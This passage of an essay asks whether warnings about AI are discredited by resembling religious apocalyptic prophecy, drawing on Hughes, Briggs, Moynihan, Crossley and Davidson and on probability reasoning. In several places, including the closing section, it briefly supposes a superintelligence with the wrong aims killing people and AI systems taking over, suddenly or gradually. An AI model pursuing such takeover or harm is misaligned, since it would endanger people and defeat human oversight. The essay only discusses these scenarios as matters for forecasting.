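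Hughes also describes a judgement shared by an optimist, Ray Kurzweil, and a pessimist, Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared that self-replicating technologies might destroy humanity. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they considered a recipe for a weapon. A year later, a team at the American National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine. Kurzweil and Joy seem to have given too little weight to the genome's use in defence, though the vaccine doesn't prove that publishing the genome was safe.

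Millennial thinking can also make people worry too little about a danger. In 2008, twelve years before the Covid-19 pandemic, Hughes thought that apocalyptic fears had helped to draw American money towards bioterrorism and away from natural epidemics, which were more likely. He added that perhaps governments had not yet felt enough apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues.

Hughes proposed a "historically informed cognitive therapy" in which people who study catastrophic risks ask whether they are ignoring facts or rival explanations that would weaken their first reaction. He also wanted them to ask what governments and collective action could change, because he thought all four biases lead people to underestimate politics.

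This is good advice for a forecaster, but it doesn't show whether a particular forecast is wrong. Hughes says he is not assessing the evidence for rapid technological change or for catastrophic risks. Someone who knows only that a forecast is "millennial" can't tell whether to raise or lower its estimate of the risk, because a pessimistic bias has probably made the estimate too high and an optimistic bias too low.

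### Which predictions belong in the record?

Readers of Briggs's post objected to his choice of comparison, and one proposed three other warnings of enormous change. In 1942 a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, though he doesn't know when. In January 2020 a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province at once. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed on the coast in giant boats, and the court dismisses him because its priests' prophecies have always been wrong. If these warnings belong in the record, it includes some correct predictions of disaster.

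Briggs replied that he meant a narrower group of claims, in which a godlike being is coming and people will find heaven if they prepare and death if they don't. A second reader thought the European conquests fit even that description surprisingly well, because the conquerors arrived with overwhelming force. The promise of heaven is harder to match, and this reader could think of far more disasters than paradises. The reader who had proposed the three warnings said they were meant only to show that AI resembles new technologies, plagues and invasions as much as it resembles the Christian story.

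The reader who proposed the three warnings also asked how many independent messianic claims there have been. If most of them imitate Judaism or Christianity, a hundred failed claims are weaker evidence than a hundred independent failures would be.

Another reader asked what Briggs would think if the man could show that prayer worked, that it was becoming more effective, and that companies had made billions of dollars from it. AI systems exist and people can test them, unlike the god in the story. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that machines can become powerful. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone or create a paradise, because nobody has yet tested one.

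The most useful reply was that a group's resemblance to earlier failed movements matters most to people who have nothing to go on except the group's word. One participant reported that when he asked effective altruists why they worried about AI, many began by saying that a lot of smart people were worried. Briggs's argument has some force against a belief held for that reason, but much less against the belief of someone who has examined the evidence.

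Briggs later separated two ideas that his post had run together. He still thought that claims about a messianic AI were very probably wrong. But he suggested that people raised in cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam may simply use messianic language to express their hopes and fears, and he said nobody should become complacent about AI because of that language.

### Nobody survives to record a success

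Nobody would be left to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true. If a hundred inhabited planets each had a 10 per cent chance of destruction in every century, about 59 would still have people after five centuries. Historians on all 59 would find that every prediction of extinction had failed, just as they would on planets that had never been in danger, and some would wrongly conclude that the danger had never been real.

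A perfect record of survival is therefore poor evidence that extinction is unlikely, though it isn't evidence that extinction is likely either. People would survive to record a plague, a war or the arrival of a perfect society, so failed predictions of these events still count fully as evidence of how reliable such forecasts are. The same is true of missed dates for AI, such as I. J. Good's.

The argument from past failures therefore counts more against singularitarians who promise an end to ageing and death than against those who warn of extinction. For both groups, the history of AI forecasting is a better guide than the history of prophecy, because AI forecasters were at least trying to predict the same thing.

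### Does religious ancestry discredit an idea?

Critics sometimes argue from a belief's origins rather than its structure. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, examines this argument in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024). He had professional ties to one side of the debate as a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, but he finds striking religious precedents for both sides.

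Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined God as an agent who could manipulate all matter and minds. They distinguished what God had chosen to do from the far wider range of things he could do. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He also compares accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who believed they could become divine by rejecting every moral restraint.

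Moynihan doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary. He turns to the dispute between Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg. Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was a disguised form of Christian hope, so people had no right to call it rational. Blumenberg replied that the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made through their own discoveries. He thought this idea was reasonable until people also expected progress to explain the purpose of history, which Christianity had taught them to ask about and then left unexplained.

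On this view, a sound idea can still go wrong when people use it to fill a gap left by religion. The claim that a powerful machine with the wrong aims could kill people is ordinary, and evidence can count for or against it. The claim that a machine with the right aims would settle every human disagreement and bring history to its best possible end is much more suspect. Moynihan expects history to continue even after people make superintelligence safe, and he thinks they should try to make the world "survivable rather than solved". He admits that he probably overstretched in the same way at the end of his own book on extinction.

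Moynihan points out that if an idea appealed to people long before anyone examined it, it may still appeal to them for reasons other than evidence. An idea's ancestry is therefore a reason to check the evidence more carefully, as Hughes also recommends.

### How much should the shape change the odds?

Probability theory offers a way to work out how much a forecast's shape should matter:

odds after = odds before × (share of true warnings with the shape ÷ share of false warnings with the shape)

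Suppose, for illustration, that a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being true before anyone considers its shape, or odds of 1 to 19. If the shape is equally common among true and false warnings, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the probability stays at 5 per cent.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of true warnings and 90 per cent of false ones have the shape. Out of 1,000 warnings, 50 are true and 950 are false. The shape appears in 30 of the true ones and 855 of the false ones. So 30 of the 885 warnings with the shape are true, or about 3.4 per cent.

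A fall from 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent is small for an argument that many critics treat as decisive. The probability would drop below 1 per cent only if the shape were more than five times as common among false warnings as among true ones. That is hard to believe if "shape" means only that the predicted change is near, total and collective, because an astronomer who found a huge asteroid on course to hit the earth next year would have to describe it the same way.

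Other features may distinguish false warnings better, such as a date taken from scripture, an escape reserved for believers, and a ready excuse for every failure. Anyone who does the calculation also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they arrived at 5 per cent by thinking about failed prophecies, they have already allowed for the forecast's resemblance to those prophecies.

Researchers could estimate the right values, which nobody can look up, but they would need a large collection of past warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The collection would have to include accurate warnings of epidemics, invasions and new weapons as well as prophecies. People who didn't know the outcomes would then judge which warnings had the millenarian shape. Books about millenarian movements can't replace such a collection, because their cases are chosen for what the believers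 expected and they seldom include accurate warnings for comparison.

Even a good collection could not contain a confirmed warning of human extinction, so the researchers would have to reason from smaller disasters. They would also have to count warnings that copy each other as a single warning.

Warnings that people acted on would be the hardest to classify. In the late 1990s programmers warned that many old computer systems, which stored years as two digits, would fail at the start of 2000. As Hughes recounts, Christian millennialists took the problem as a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and 1 January passed without major failures. Many analysts believe the work prevented them, though people still dispute whether it was worth the cost. A critic who counts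 this as one more failed prophecy could be mistaking a successful warning for a false one.

### A word for discrediting opponents

The label also has a political history, which helps to explain why people use it so readily. In *Is Everything We Don't Like "Apocalyptic?"*, Crossley (2024) traces how scholars came to treat apocalyptic movements as irrational threats. The idea is much older than modern scholarship. England's ruling class remembered John Ball, a millenarian priest in the 1381 uprising, as a devilish danger for centuries. Crossley considers Norman Cohn its most influential modern source. Cohn wrote during the Cold War and assumed that liberalism and social democracy were the sane alternative to Nazism and Communism.

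The Communist historian A. L. Morton admired Cohn's research but objected that he used it as a "weapon against Communism" and relied too much on paranoia to explain why people might want to overthrow a social order. Morton had political reasons too, since he regarded the same rebels as forerunners of socialism. According to Crossley, their two traditions largely agree that these movements were important and disagree mainly about whether they were a good thing.

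Crossley connects Cohn's approach with Alberto Toscano's work on the idea of fanaticism. In Crossley's summary, Toscano shows that Western writers regularly present the fanatic as beyond reason, compromise and debate. They treat this figure as the same in every century, whatever conditions produced it, and have found it in Nazism, Communism and Islam. Calling opponents fanatics is convenient because it avoids having to answer their arguments. Crossley's British example is the former Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, whose critics often called his supporters a "cult" or a "sect".

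Marc Andreessen's phrase "apocalypse cult" can have the same effect in the argument over AI, because a reader who accepts it may see no need to ask whether the warnings are true. Critics of the industry use the comparison for a different political purpose. An introduction to a forum on religion and AI at The Immanent Frame complains that talk of a "coming robot God" distracts from the growing power of corporations. That may be fair, but it doesn't tell us how dangerous AI is.

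People have misused the label, but that doesn't make it false. If an idea can be right despite its religious origins, the label can be right despite its origins in the Cold War. A group might have unscrupulous critics and still match Cohn's definition.

### Can apocalyptic politics be defended?

Some political theorists accept that a movement is apocalyptic but don't think this is reason enough to condemn it. In *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024), the sociologist Joe Davidson calls his position "anti-anti-apocalypticism". He agrees with the critics that visions of the end are dangerous, because they encourage people to think history has only one path. Rulers who are certain paradise will follow destruction may decide to hasten the destruction. People who expect only a catastrophe may give up, or may accept surveillance and military action they would otherwise reject.

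Davidson compares apocalyptic visions with war, which is always dangerous but, he thinks, sometimes unavoidable. Just war theorists examine why a side is fighting, how it fights and what it wants to achieve. Davidson proposes examining an apocalyptic movement's causes, conduct and desired consequences in a similar way. Nazi millenarianism fails this test immediately because of the world it wanted to create.

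Davidson also discusses two other theorists, who focus on conduct. Alison McQueen defends people who describe the end of the world to prevent it, as long as they don't insist on a single solution. Ben Jones defends hopes for an ideal society if believers admit they are uncertain about the future, because admitting this will make them slower to justify violence.

Davidson thinks good conduct is not enough and that it also matters who is speaking. He defends an apocalypse "from below", the vision of an oppressed group that can't become free while society keeps its present structure. His main example is the long tradition of Black millenarianism in the Americas, including Nat Turner's 1831 slave revolt. He argues that imagining the end of the world shows people in that position how deeply their oppression is built into it and lets them picture a different one. He does not extend this defence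 to the visions of powerful groups.

The AI safety community does fairly well on conduct, since its forecasters publish probabilities and revise them. Campaigners who accept only a complete halt fit McQueen's standard less well. The community does badly on Davidson's main test, because many of its members are well educated and some have influence with governments. Accelerationists with large investments in AI do worse. But this tests whether a kind of politics is defensible, and a rich astronomer's warning about an asteroid could fail it and still be accurate.

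### What a careful scholar can learn from the comparison

The comparison is more useful for predicting how believers will behave than for judging what they believe. *End of world beliefs are common*, the abstract of a psychological study, reports that a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. The study covers responses to several dangers, including climate change and AI (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures. So a scholar predicting whether a group will campaign, wait or despair should find out who its members think is in control.

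The comparison can also help identify who might become violent. Hughes warned that believers who give particular scientists or companies a special role in the end of the world may attack them, as the Unabomber attacked people he associated with modern technology. The attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026 is a reason to take that warning seriously, whatever a court decides about the accused man's motives. Hughes preferred rules that cover a whole field of research to campaigns against named individuals.

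Forecasters can use the comparison to check their own work. A reader of Briggs's post suspected that people pay too much attention to stories in which a single superintelligence suddenly takes over, because these resemble the arrival of a god. People may neglect stories in which many systems gradually take over the economy, even if these are just as likely, because they are more complicated and less familiar. A forecaster who notices this can examine the gradual scenario as carefully as the sudden one.
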